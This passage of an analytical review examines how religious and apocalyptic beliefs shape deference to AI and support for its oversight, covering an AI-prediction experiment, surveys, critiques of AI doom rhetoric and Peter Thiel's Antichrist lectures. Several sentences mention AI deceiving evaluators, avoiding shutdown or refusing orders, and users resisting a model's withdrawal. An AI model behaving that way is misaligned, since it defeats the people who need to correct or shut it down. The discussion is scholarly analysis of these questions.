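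Across the three situations, people made the equivalent of the Box B choice 10.6% of the time when nobody had predicted their behavior, compared with 26.7% when an AI had predicted it and 36.6% when human experts had. People seem to respond to predictions in general, and more strongly to those from humans. Some participants rejected the AI on principle. For example, some said they would not want to work for a company that used one to judge candidates. Such objections could reduce an AI's influence even among people who think its predictions are accurate.

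In the fourth study, 201 people played the box game five times and saw the result after each round. For half, the AI always predicted Box B alone, and for the other half it always predicted both boxes. In the second group, anyone who took Box B alone got nothing, and fewer people chose it alone as the rounds went on. Still, 30.6% took it alone in the last round, about twice the 15.3% who did so with a random device in the second study.

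Naito and Shirado overstate this result when they describe it as an effect that remained after five consecutive failures by the AI. The AI's prediction failed only when a participant took Box B alone, so those who had taken both boxes had seen it predict correctly. Nobody could have seen more than four failures before the fifth choice.

Participants also did not know that the AI could not learn from their choices. Some may have kept taking Box B alone, hoping the AI would learn from this and start filling it, which would be a sensible strategy in a repeated game. The people with the random device played only once, so they had no reason to do this. In a fairer comparison, participants would learn before playing five rounds that the AI had already made all its predictions.

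The AI also appeared to improve. The share of its predictions that matched people's choices rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, although the AI never changed its predictions. Most of the improvement came from people who learned to take both boxes because Box B kept turning out to be empty. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Anyone who evaluates a predictive system by counting its correct predictions could mistakenly credit the system for a change in the people it makes predictions about.

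The experiments provide better evidence of deference than most surveys because participants in three of the four studies gave up real money. In the single-round studies, participants chose before learning the AI's prediction, so they were responding to its supposed knowledge. Naito and Shirado compare this influence to that of oracles, prophets and diviners. It is not authority in Weber's sense, because the AI gave no command.

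Naito and Shirado did not measure religiosity, so their results are evidence that people can treat an AI somewhat like an oracle, but not that they feel religious devotion to it. Researchers could test whether faith plays a part by giving the same task to believers and nonbelievers. If religion makes people more likely to treat AI as an oracle, believers should give up the dollar more often than nonbelievers when an AI predicts their choice, but not when a wheel determines what is in the box.

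## End-of-the-world beliefs and support for drastic action

Beliefs about the end of the world matter for oversight because they may affect whether people want governments to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who expects God to end the world at an appointed time may see little point in restricting AI, while someone who expects humans to destroy it may want restrictions urgently. Researchers have surveyed people to look for such differences, but mostly in attitudes to dangers other than AI.

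### How many Americans expect the end

Estimates of how many people hold end-of-the-world beliefs depend heavily on the question asked. In an April 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 10,156 US adults, 39% said that "we are living in the end times." The share was 76% among Protestants in historically Black churches, 63% among evangelical Protestants, 27% among Catholics and 23% among people with no religious affiliation.

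Fewer people expect to see the end themselves. In the same survey, 55% believed that Jesus would return to Earth someday, an event that many Christians associate with the end of the present world. Only 10% of respondents, and 21% of evangelicals, thought this would definitely or probably happen in their lifetime. Many people who say they live in the end times therefore seem to mean an era of unknown length rather than the next few decades.

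Verasight's *Just over half believe the final battle between good and evil* (2026) found even wider agreement with a different statement. Of the 1,000 Americans surveyed, 52% agreed that the final battle between good and evil "is upon us." The statement also said that "we must stand with the full armor of God", so some people may have agreed in order to express their faith, without expecting the world to end soon.

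### Five parts of a belief about the end

Earlier studies mostly treated belief in the apocalypse as a single thing and asked whether people thought the end was near. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, divided it into parts. They developed a questionnaire of 25 items in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. It measures five things:

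- closeness, or how soon the end will come
- human cause, or whether people will bring it about
- divine cause, or whether God or another supernatural force will
- personal control, or how much influence a person feels they have over it
- emotional valence, or whether the end will ultimately be good or bad

A person can score high on both divine cause and personal control. In Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*, the historian Matthew Gabriele says that Calvinists, who believe in predestination, may conclude that nothing they do can affect the end, while Catholic and Orthodox traditions give humans more agency. Christians in those traditions might believe that God will end the world but that supporting a just king or a reform movement could delay it.

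People also disagree about what "the end" means. Billet told the makers of DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilization, and others the physical destruction of Earth. Two people who say the end is equally near may therefore be imagining very different events.

The preregistered main survey took place in mid-2025. Its 1,409 US participants included Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate.

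Respondents also said whether they would support extreme action against the risk. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, quotes the three actions from the paper: spending 10% of US gross domestic product (GDP) on the risk, "instituting martial law", and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order".

Felton reports that 28.9% of participants in Billet and colleagues' study agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. That is nearly three times the share in Pew's survey who expected Jesus to return in their lifetime, but the study's question also covered nuclear war, climate change and any other cause. The researchers also recruited participants for religious variety, so their sample may not represent the country.

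### Who supports extreme action

According to *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026), people who thought the end of the world was close saw the risk they were assigned as more severe and were more supportive of extreme action. People who expected humans to cause the end also saw the risk as more severe, but those who expected God to cause it were less supportive of extreme action.

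Accounts of the study differ on whether believing that humans will cause the end of the world also predicts support for extreme action. Felton writes that it does, while Petrova links this belief only to perceived risk. *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a press release from the University of British Columbia's psychology department, reports greater support among people who believed that the end was near and that humans were causing it. The belief that the end was near could explain that result by itself.

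Billet says in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* that people who feel they have some control over the apocalypse are more willing to accept dramatic government intervention. This makes sense if they also believe that intervention can work.

The beliefs explained a moderate share of the differences between people. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that they accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. In most surveys, religiosity explained far less of the variation in attitudes to AI. StudyFinds calls the beliefs strong predictors of "risk behavior", but the survey measured only what people said.

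Part of the relationship with perceived risk may be close to true by definition, since someone who believes that humans will soon destroy the world must already think that at least one human-made danger is severe. Worry about the danger may also have come before the belief, as when a person reads about nuclear weapons or AI and concludes that the end is near. The relationships remained after Billet and colleagues controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, but these controls cannot establish whether the belief or the worry came first.

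The result for divine cause is harder to explain as an overlap between survey questions, because believing that God will end the world does not by definition include a view on martial law or public spending. This makes it the survey's best evidence that religious teaching could weaken support for preventing disasters, although it is only a correlation.

### Differences between religious groups

Evangelicals and Muslims were especially likely to expect the end of the world to have a divine cause and to see it as good, or at least as a step toward something better. Among the Christian groups, evangelicals also thought the end was closest. Muslims had the highest average scores across the five parts of the scale. Nonreligious people believed least strongly that the end was near or would have a divine cause, and they did not see it as good, but they believed about as strongly as everyone else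 that humans could cause it.

Evangelicals and Muslims both scored high on belief in a divine cause, which predicted less support for extreme action, and on a positive view of the end, which predicted more. Evangelicals' sense that the end is close should also raise their support. Each group's overall position depends on how strong these relationships are, so the results don't show that either group opposes preventive action. It would be better to ask them directly in a survey than to infer their position from one belief.

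Younger people generally held stronger end-of-the-world beliefs than older people. But among evangelicals these beliefs were about equally strong at every age, and among Muslims they seemed to be stronger at older ages. A congregation of mostly older people may therefore hold stronger or weaker end-of-the-world beliefs than its neighbors, depending on its tradition.

All these comparisons cover nonreligious people and followers of Abrahamic religions in North America. Hindus and Buddhists, many of whom see time as cyclical, may think of the end of the world as the end of one age and the beginning of another.

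### The puzzle of people who welcome the end

People who expected the end of the world to be good were more willing to tolerate global risks, but they were also more supportive of extreme action to prevent those risks. Billet and colleagues call this puzzling. Someone who looks forward to the end should have less reason to accept martial law to stop it. The result remained after accounting for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

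The choice of extreme actions may explain part of the relationship. A person who expects a better world to follow the end of this one might welcome the overthrow of the government and social order, whatever the danger. If so, the relationship should be strong for overthrowing the government and weak for spending 10% of GDP, which the researchers could test by analyzing the three actions separately.

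Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever a survey presents. This tendency could produce the puzzling combination even among people who have given little thought to the apocalypse, and it may also have made Barna's practicing Christians look more ambivalent than they are.

Billet told DW that people who believe they have a role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. Such people might support action because they think it matters rather than out of fear.

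Research on belief in an afterlife gives this idea mixed support. *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, by Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, reports five studies. In the first two, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting the end of humanity. In the other three, the researchers prompted thoughts of symbolic immortality, the sense of living on through something that outlasts one's own life. Soul believers then became more resistant to scientific evidence for such predictions. People who expect to survive death may still care whether anything they value on Earth survives.

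Some technologists also describe the arrival of advanced AI in hopeful apocalyptic terms. If viewing the end of the world positively makes people tolerant of risk and willing to take drastic steps, these technologists might both accept dangerous AI development and support sweeping political change.

### From martial law to AI regulation

The three extreme actions go far beyond ordinary AI regulation, which might require a company to test its models before release or give inspectors access to its records. The extreme actions include spending 10% of US GDP, about $3 trillion a year, and imposing martial law, which would suspend normal civilian government. Many people who reject all three would still support a safety test, so opposition to extreme action is weak evidence of opposition to oversight. The UC Irvine press release blurs this difference when it says that people who expect a divine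 cause were less likely to support "preventive measures".

Support for extreme action can conflict with oversight. Overthrowing the government, for example, would remove the courts and agencies that can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. Someone who chose this option might distrust AI companies and regulators equally.

The survey provides less evidence about AI than its size implies. Respondents were randomly assigned to one of five kinds of risk, so only about 280 would have answered about technology, a category that included disinformation as well as AI. In a group that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.12 to be statistically significant. Dividing the group by religion into six would leave fewer than 50 people in each, on average. The paper's abstract and the universities' press releases describe results for the five kinds of risk together, not for technology alone.

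Separate results would matter because people may connect technology, but not a debt crisis, with the end of the world. For example, sermons that link AI to the Book of Revelation could make a believer see AI as part of God's plan or as an evil to resist. Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World*, a project on public attitudes to extinction, could provide more direct evidence because it covers AI and asks about policies to protect people.

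### Climate policy and the Second Coming

An older study of climate policy seems to contradict the finding that people who expect the end soon want more action. In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, Barker and Bearce (2013) found that Americans who believed in Christian end-times theology were less likely than others to support policies to curb global warming. They argued that people who expect the world to end have less reason to accept the immediate costs of climate policy, since its benefits may not arrive for decades.

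Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* quotes an estimate that belief in the Second Coming, the return of Jesus, reduces the probability of strongly agreeing that the government should act "by more than 12 percent". This could mean 12 percentage points or a relative drop of 12%. If half of nonbelievers strongly agreed, the first would leave 38% of believers in strong agreement and the second 44%. Many believers would still strongly favor action in either case.

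The study found that people who believe in Jesus's return were less likely to support certain policies, though a person can oppose a particular policy and still care about the environment. Some reactions on both sides exaggerated this finding. International Science News ran the headline *US Won't Act On Climate Change Because Citizens Believe World Is Ending* (2013). Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?* dismissed as absurd the conclusion that such believers probably don't care about environmental devastation.

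Pew's figures weaken the time-horizon explanation because most people who believe that Jesus will return do not expect it in their lifetime. About half of evangelicals were unsure whether it would happen that soon, and another 21% thought it definitely or probably would not. People with no date in mind have little reason to ignore the next fifty years. Some may discount the distant future slightly, but belief in the Second Coming is a poor measure of how soon someone expects the world to end.

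Billet and colleagues' results suggest a different explanation. In their survey, believing that the end of the world was near predicted more support for extreme action, while believing that it would have a divine cause predicted less. Belief in the Second Coming involves a divine cause, so the believers in Barker and Bearce's study may have been less supportive because they thought God controlled the future, rather than because they thought it would be short. This explanation is tentative because Barker and Bearce's study asked about climate policy, while Billet and colleagues' survey asked about extreme measures against many kinds of risk.

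Beliefnet's account of Pew's survey suggests that 51% of people who believe humanity is living in the end times considered climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 62% of other adults. Based on the evidence from Billet and colleagues, one would expect people who think the end is close to worry more. Politics may help explain the difference. Republicans in Pew's survey were more likely than Democrats to say that humanity is living in the end times, and 76% of Republicans in Barker and Bearce's 2006 sample believed in the Second Coming, according to Dolan (2013). Many Republicans also oppose climate regulation for reasons unrelated to prophecy.

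*Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* also reports mixed evidence on how apocalyptic belief affects climate attitudes. It describes research on mostly young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as a possibility of renewal rather than outright destruction. A person with that view might still want to look after the world in the meantime.

Even if Barker and Bearce are right about climate policy, their argument may not carry over to AI, because it depends on a long delay between a policy's costs and its benefits. A believer who expects the world to end in thirty years could still expect to benefit from preventing an AI disaster that could happen in five. The argument would apply mainly to rules whose benefits are several decades away.

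### Whether talk of doom distracts from present harms

Apocalyptic warnings could also affect people who have no beliefs about the end of the world. Critics say that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts from the harm it already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It also cites a *Washington Post* article in which critics said such warnings "sound closer to a religion than research". The writer on The Immanent Frame who objected to stories of a "robot God" made a similar argument about corporate power.

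In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea on individuals in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second in May, and 4,800 Americans for the third in June.

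In each experiment, some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

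On a five-point scale, the warnings raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. If the warnings distracted people from AI's present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values for the number of hypotheses they tested, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

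| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Difference in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

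The only sign of distraction was the lower rating of impact in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not reappear in the larger June experiment, where participants rated every statement instead of one from each category. The June result makes a drop in impact ratings of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. Participants in general also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

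These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people dismiss present harms. But participants could rate both kinds of harm as serious, while in everyday life people have limited attention. Someone equally worried about extinction and biased hiring software may have time to write to a legislator about only one. Months of frightening news could also have effects that five headlines do not. In Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

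Hoes and Gilardi collected data more directly related to oversight, including whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in May, whether they supported AI governance. The main article reports only the ratings of AI's effects, so it does not show whether warnings of doom change what people want governments to do. The experiments also did not compare people with different beliefs about the end of the world. A warning about extinction might affect people differently depending on whether they expect God to protect humanity.

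Institutions could still be distracted even if individuals are not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Zurich findings count against a simple version of the argument, but notes that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A government office with ten specialists must decide how many should study extinction and how many discrimination, however worried the public is about both.

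*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported at this wider level too. It cites evidence that attention to AI's immediate problems has not fallen, and in some cases has grown, alongside discussion of existential risk. This counts against the idea that one topic has replaced the other, though attention to present harms might have grown faster if people had talked less about extinction.

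## Salvation and apocalypse in writing about AI

Ideas about salvation and the end of the world also appear in books about robotics, jokes on social media and speeches about AI regulation. Scholars study them by collecting texts, looking for recurring themes, and comparing those themes with religious writings. From this they can learn what people wrote and where the language may have come from, but not how many readers agreed or whether any came to defer to AI or oppose its regulation. The findings still matter for oversight because critics use them to dismiss warnings about AI as a kind of faith.

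### Salvation by machine

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religion scholar Geraci compared popular books about robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He developed the comparison in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He relied mainly on four books that the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published between 1988 and 2005.

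| Theme | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies limit what people can learn, and then die |
| What will change it | God will soon defeat evil | Machine intelligence will soon overtake humanity's |
| Where people will live | A new kingdom without evil | Cyberspace |
| How people will change | They will receive glorified bodies | They will upload their minds into machines |
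| What will happen to the dead | God will raise them | Computers will simulate them |

Both groups of writers treat the change as certain. The ancient writers saw it as part of God's plan, while Moravec and Kurzweil expect it to come from evolution and the exponential growth of computing. Almost all the modern authors reject the Jewish and Christian God, but some of the religious content is explicit. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion.

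Geraci's claim that these beliefs result from Jewish and Christian ones is less convincing. People who fear death may imagine escaping it in similar ways without borrowing from each other. He also chose books that fit the pattern well, and even among these authors there were exceptions, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expected people to add computers to their brains rather than abandon their bodies. Geraci's comparison with Japan gives his claim some support, because popular ideas about robots there drew on Buddhism and Shinto and did not promise an escape from the body.

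Geraci worried that books like these influence why governments and companies fund robotics, whether or not the predictions are accurate. He wanted the books' religious claims to be open to public debate. He mainly studied hopeful authors, so he writes mostly about enthusiasm for building AI and says little about people who want to restrict it.

### Blessed by the algorithm

People other than futurists also use religious language about AI. For *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020) searched Twitter for the title phrase, found 181 posts from September 2014 to October 2019, and sorted them by hand.

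| Subject of the post | Number |
|---|---|
| A blessing with no stated reason | 54 |
| Work assigned by an app | 33 |
| Success or failure of a user's own content | 31 |
| Recommendations, such as songs or videos | 19 |
| Specifically religious elements | 15 |
| Complaints and other negative comments | 7 |
| Science fiction | 3 |
| More than one of these | 19 |

Eleven of the posts in the last row also had specifically religious elements, such as altars or prayers. That makes 26 such posts, or about 14% of the total. Most users only borrowed one religious phrase.

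The posts are also not independent of one another. Their number peaked in March 2018 after Keith Coleman, a vice president at Twitter, quoted a Lyft driver who felt "blessed by the algorithm". Many users responded to Coleman's post or shared it with comments.

Singler argues that even jokes and metaphors can matter, because online conversation can help a new religious movement seem legitimate. She acknowledges that demonstrating an effect on wider public discussion would require a much larger, offline study.

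The posts suggest several ways to win the algorithm's favor, including luck, prayer, virtue and money. A driver who thinks that good jobs go to the deserving may try harder to please the app instead of asking Lyft how it assigns rides. But people can also use religious language while seeing clearly who is in charge. In the earliest post in the collection, the writer was evidently making a point about advertising when they predicted that a chewing gum brand's updates would "be blessed by the Algorithm" because the brand had money.

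### The argument that AI belief is disguised religion

Some writers treat belief in superintelligence as a form of religion. *Building God, Fearing Doom* (Woodward, 2026) introduces a podcast about "a theology of sorts" in Silicon Valley, shared by people who hope AI will overcome death and people who fear it will end civilization. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, draws on Geraci to describe the hopeful version of this belief as a dream, and compares the fearful version to a list of dated predictions of the apocalypse.

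People in the AI industry sometimes encourage comparisons with religion. RAND notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared starting a technology company to starting a religion, though his remark applies to companies in general, not just those building AI.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made a related and influential criticism in a 2024 paper. They coined the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for "Transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalist ideology, Effective Altruism, and Longtermism", according to *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. These overlapping movements include transhumanism, the belief that technology should overcome human limits, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority.

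Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI comes from values rooted in twentieth-century eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity through selective breeding. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps their makers avoid accountability. Religion is not the paper's main criticism, but according to doabell's *Talk by Dr. Gebru*, notes on one of her lectures, Gebru has also described the movements that hold these values as containing a utopia and an eschatology (a doctrine about the end of the world).

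The argument that AI belief is disguised religion usually leaves some steps unstated. In full, it might go like this:

1. Belief in superintelligence includes an all-powerful being, a coming break in history, and salvation or destruction for everyone.
2. Beliefs with these features are religious.
3. People hold religious beliefs because of faith, fear or hope rather than evidence.
4. Governments should therefore not base policy on forecasts about superintelligence.

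Geraci's work supports the first step for some writers. The second step depends on the definition of religion. The third fails because a belief can have religious features and still rest on evidence.

### Why resemblance does not settle the question

A forecast's resemblance to apocalyptic religion does not determine whether it is true. Moravec and Kurzweil predicted both rapid gains in machine intelligence and the uploading of human minds. Machines have become far more capable since Geraci's 2010 article, but nobody has uploaded a mind. Both predictions fit the same apocalyptic pattern, so the pattern could not be used to tell which would be more accurate.

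Singler discusses a version of this reply from the religion scholar Randall Reed. Reed finds it understandable that people describe AI as godlike, but adds that a superintelligent AI might really have godlike power and so endanger humanity. Singler objects that such scenarios are products of an apocalyptic culture. Both could be right, because a culture can make people quick to imagine a danger that is also real.

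A superintelligent AI also differs from a traditional god in important ways. In 2002 the futurist Mitchell Howe addressed the comparison in a list of questions and answers about the "Sysop", a hypothetical AI that would run the world as a system operator runs a computer. Singler quotes his reply that the Sysop would not expect worship, could not take credit for creating the universe, and would take orders from mortals. This is a strong argument against the hopeful version of the belief but a weak one against the fearful version, in which the AI stops taking orders.

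The fearful version also differs from traditional belief in God because Jews, Christians and Muslims generally believe that God is perfectly good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his "orthogonality thesis" that a highly intelligent AI could pursue almost any goal, so its intelligence would not guarantee its goodness. People can examine that claim by argument, without accepting anyone's revelation.

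Experiments can test other parts of the warnings, such as whether a model deceives its evaluators or tries to avoid being shut down, and other laboratories can repeat them. The forecast that a future superintelligence would destroy humanity can't be tested in advance, because it depends on reasoning from today's systems to much more powerful ones. Critics should concentrate their objections on that reasoning.

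Thelot's comparison with failed doomsday predictions has some force against a prediction that rests only on the predictor's confidence, but less against a warning that comes with test results. The record is also bound to look one-sided, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

The comparison with religion can still be a good reason to check how believers handle contrary evidence. If someone keeps postponing the date of catastrophe or utopia without changing anything else in the argument, their confidence deserves less weight.

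### What the label does to calls for oversight

Calling a warning religious could make people less willing to act on it, but this is a guess. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of doom distract people from present harms, but not how people respond when a critic calls such warnings a religion. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same warning, adding that criticism for a random half, and then asking everyone whether they support a specific law, such as one requiring safety tests.

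The religious label applies to hopeful technologists too, but it probably hurts calls for oversight more than it hurts AI companies. Supporters of a safety law have to persuade legislators, who may be reluctant to act on something that sounds like prophecy. A company can keep building AI whatever legislators think of its founders' hopes.

People who attack the AI safety movement as an ideology may want regulators to do very different things. Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop pursuing a supposedly all-knowing system and work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". The investor Peter Thiel, who opposes AI regulation, told an audience in 2026 that effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, "has brainwashed" many of those who work on it.

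### Peter Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, makes an explicitly Christian argument against global regulation of technology. He presented it in San Francisco in September and October 2025, in four private lectures about the Antichrist, the figure who opposes Christ before the end of the world in Christian tradition. According to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), Thiel argued that people who propose limits on technology threaten to bring about global totalitarian rule.

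Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes recordings that show how Thiel reached this conclusion. He cited Matthew 24:6, a verse about wars and rumors of wars, as evidence that the Antichrist will gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon. He also cited 1 Thessalonians 5:3, which warns of sudden destruction when people talk of "peace and safety", as evidence that the Antichrist will promise both. Thiel fears that people frightened of catastrophe will accept a world government that offers to protect them by controlling science.

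Peter Thiel concluded that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science." Among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist" he named Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both warn about AI, and the climate activist Greta Thunberg. He later softened the accusation in a July 2026 essay written with Sam Wolfe for the religious journal First Things. According to *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the essay portrays such people as naive rather than evil, because they do not see that they are helping to build the treaties and regulators a future tyrant would need.

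Thiel took the lectures to Paris and Rome, and then to Nashville in the fall of 2026. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that in Nashville Thiel accused the former US president and the pope of using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular. He also disagrees with some of the people who build AI. A few weeks earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk had backed him.

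Part of Thiel's argument does not depend on the Bible. Governments have often used fear to justify new powers, and a world state that controlled AI could be very hard to remove. But most proposals for oversight fall far short of a world state. A national law that requires safety tests does not create one, and international inspections need not lead to one either, as more than fifty years of inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggest. Thiel would have to explain why AI treaties would turn out differently.

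The biblical part is harder to test because the signs fit so many people. Smiley (2026), who attended the Nashville lectures, points out in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* that Thiel himself has extreme wealth, influence and technology that helps states watch their citizens. The columnist Ross Douthat had already suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist could use Palantir's tools. If the same method can identify both a regulator and an opponent of regulation as the Antichrist, it gives little guidance on policy.

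### How theologians answered

Much of the theological dispute is about the *katechon*, or "restrainer", an unexplained force in the Second Letter to the Thessalonians that holds back a "lawless one". Christians have often identified the lawless one with the Antichrist. Thiel described the United States as a natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist, since it could resist a one-world state or become the center of one.

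Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian theologian, has known Thiel since the 1990s. WIRED's *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* finds that Thiel's language often mirrors Palaver's scholarship, which criticized the ideas of Carl Schmitt, a Nazi jurist who believed in the *katechon*. Palaver's *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025) responded to Thiel's earlier statements several months before the San Francisco lectures.

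Palaver argues that the restrainer is a human force that uses some violence to prevent more, and that nothing about it is holy. Treating a state as the restrainer can give its actions religious approval. In 2024, for example, a council chaired by the head of the Russian Orthodox Church called Russia a *katechon* (restrainer) and its war against Ukraine holy. Palaver credits Thiel with recognizing that the restrainer can turn into the Antichrist, but thinks Thiel still puts too much hope in it.

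Palaver also notices a tension between the two biblical letters. The first warns against promises of peace and security, but the restrainer in the second offers such security. Thiel relies on both letters. If a promise of safety is a mark of the Antichrist, it should count not only against a regulator but also against a powerful state that promises to hold the Antichrist back.

Palaver wants nations to give up some of their sovereignty and cooperate while remaining distinct, rather than form an empire or a world state. Thiel's argument leaves little room for this option, although such cooperation is closer to what an international agreement on AI would involve.

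Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* raises the simpler objection that the biblical figure is lawless, whereas Thiel's Antichrist has too many laws. Thiel could answer that a tyrant may use law to gain power and then ignore it. Thiel and Wolfe draw on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a popular humanitarian who promises peace. Because the story is fiction, it can illustrate this reading of the Bible but can't confirm it.

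In *Peter Thiel in Rome*, the Jesuit priest Antonio Spadaro (2026) is more sympathetic to Thiel than most critics are. He agrees that technology could become an instrument of total control and that peace can hide injustice, but he objects that Thiel's remedies would make both more likely. Thiel favors faster development, competition between great powers and less regulation, and he invests in AI and surveillance. Spadaro also writes that Thiel's theology leaves out the poor, except as people to compensate later.

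Other Christian writers reject the choice between catastrophe and tyranny. Christensen, in *Antichrist or Armageddon?*, urges people to resist both and to build communities that can withstand fear. This is sensible pastoral advice, but it does not cover which powers a regulator should have. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who advises the Vatican on technology, is harsher and considers Thiel's view a heresy, according to Patheos' *Peter Thiel's Political & Theological Vision* (2026).

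Thiel's financial interests are a good reason to examine his argument carefully, but they do not refute it, just as a resemblance to prophecy does not refute a warning about AI. Lichtenberg's objection that Thiel's framing leaves no room for debate is better. If regulation prepares the way for the Antichrist, discussing how to design a good regulator has little point. Thiel's view that his opponents are naive allows for their good faith, but it still makes any compromise with them look dangerous.

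It is not clear how many people Thiel has persuaded. *Corrupting the Katechon* (Farrow, 2026) reports that Thiel's first essay with Wolfe was First Things' second most popular article of 2025, but people may read an article because it is controversial. In Billet and colleagues' survey, believers in a divinely caused end were less supportive of extreme action, which fatalism might explain. Thiel, by contrast, told his San Francisco audience that they had choices to make. A listener who agreed with him would have a reason to campaign against AI treaties.

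### The charge of idolatry

Some religious scholars worry more that people might worship AI than about who will regulate it. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, a post on the blog of the New Testament scholar James McGrath, religionprof (2026) says the main concern is that "humans will treat the work of their hands as divine," rather than an AI rebellion. The wording recalls the Hebrew Bible, which mocks idols as objects that people make and then worship.

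Singler summarizes similar points made by earlier theologians. In 2018 Noreen Herzfeld compared AI to the enchanted broom in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. The broom does what it is told and causes a flood, because the apprentice wanted power and did not understand the spell. In 2019 Michael Morelli compared technologies such as chatbots to the altar "to an unknown god" that the apostle Paul found in Athens. Morelli thought people should ask who is behind the altar.

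The charge of idolatry is mainly about deference, since someone who considers an AI divine is unlikely to check its answers. It can also support institutional oversight, because asking who is behind a chatbot leads to the company that trained it and to whether anyone can hold that company to account. RAND makes the related point that trust in the divine has traditionally passed through clergy, scriptures and communities with long experience of accountability.

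McGrath's worry is more compatible with the fear of a rogue AI than his wording suggests, because devotees who resisted the shutdown of a system they revered could make a technical failure worse.

People can treat a machine as sacred without deferring to it. Geraci reports that when Japanese factories first introduced industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers offered the robots flowers. The workers could still switch the robots off. In Shinto, manufactured objects can have sacred power, so these ceremonies did not carry the stigma that idolatry has in the Bible.

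## Case reports of people who treat chatbots as spiritual beings

Some people already treat chatbots much as critics of idolatry fear. Since early 2025, journalists and researchers have described users who came to believe that a chatbot had awakened or had chosen them for a mission. These reports are relevant mainly to deference. The campaign to save GPT-4o, a model OpenAI withdrew, is also relevant to oversight, because users tried to stop the company from changing its own product.

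### How a conversation turns spiritual

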